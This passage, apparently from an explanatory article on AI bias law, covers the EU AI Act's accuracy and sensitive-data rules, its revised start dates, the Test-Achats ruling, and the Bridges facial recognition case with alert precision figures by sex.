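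The Act leaves the choice of accuracy measure largely to the supplier. A supplier of the test in the first example could truthfully report an accuracy of 89% for the group with a 10% base rate without revealing that more than half of the flags in that group are wrong. A customer who needs precision by group has to ask the supplier for it.

Measuring and correcting a gap requires data on group membership, which European data protection law often restricts. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets suppliers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or religion, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Suppliers must limit access to the sensitive data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so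 the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Under amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Permission to use sensitive data to correct bias is not permission to set thresholds by group. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had let insurers use accurate statistics to charge men and women different premiums. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly offers no general defence for treating someone worse because of race or sex, however good the statistics, though it allows employers and others to justify differences based on age.

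British public bodies also have a duty to check for bias. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the force's use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. The Court of Appeal found, among other things, that the force had breached section 149 of the Equality Act, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex.

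The court held that the force had to make reasonable inquiries about bias whether or not any existed. It did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer's refusal to reveal its training data for commercial reasons did not relieve the force of this duty, and having an officer confirm each match before acting was not enough to meet it.

The evidence in the case included precision by sex, though not under that name. Of 188 alerts on men, 64 were correct (34%), compared with 18 of 102 on women (18%). The force attributed a number of the false alerts on women to two faces on the watchlist that tended to match many people. The section 149 duty is continuing, so it also applied to the forces that learned in 2024 of bias in their searches of the national database and had the higher threshold reversed a month later. The duty requires a public body to find out about a gap and take it seriously,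 but does not specify which correction to choose.
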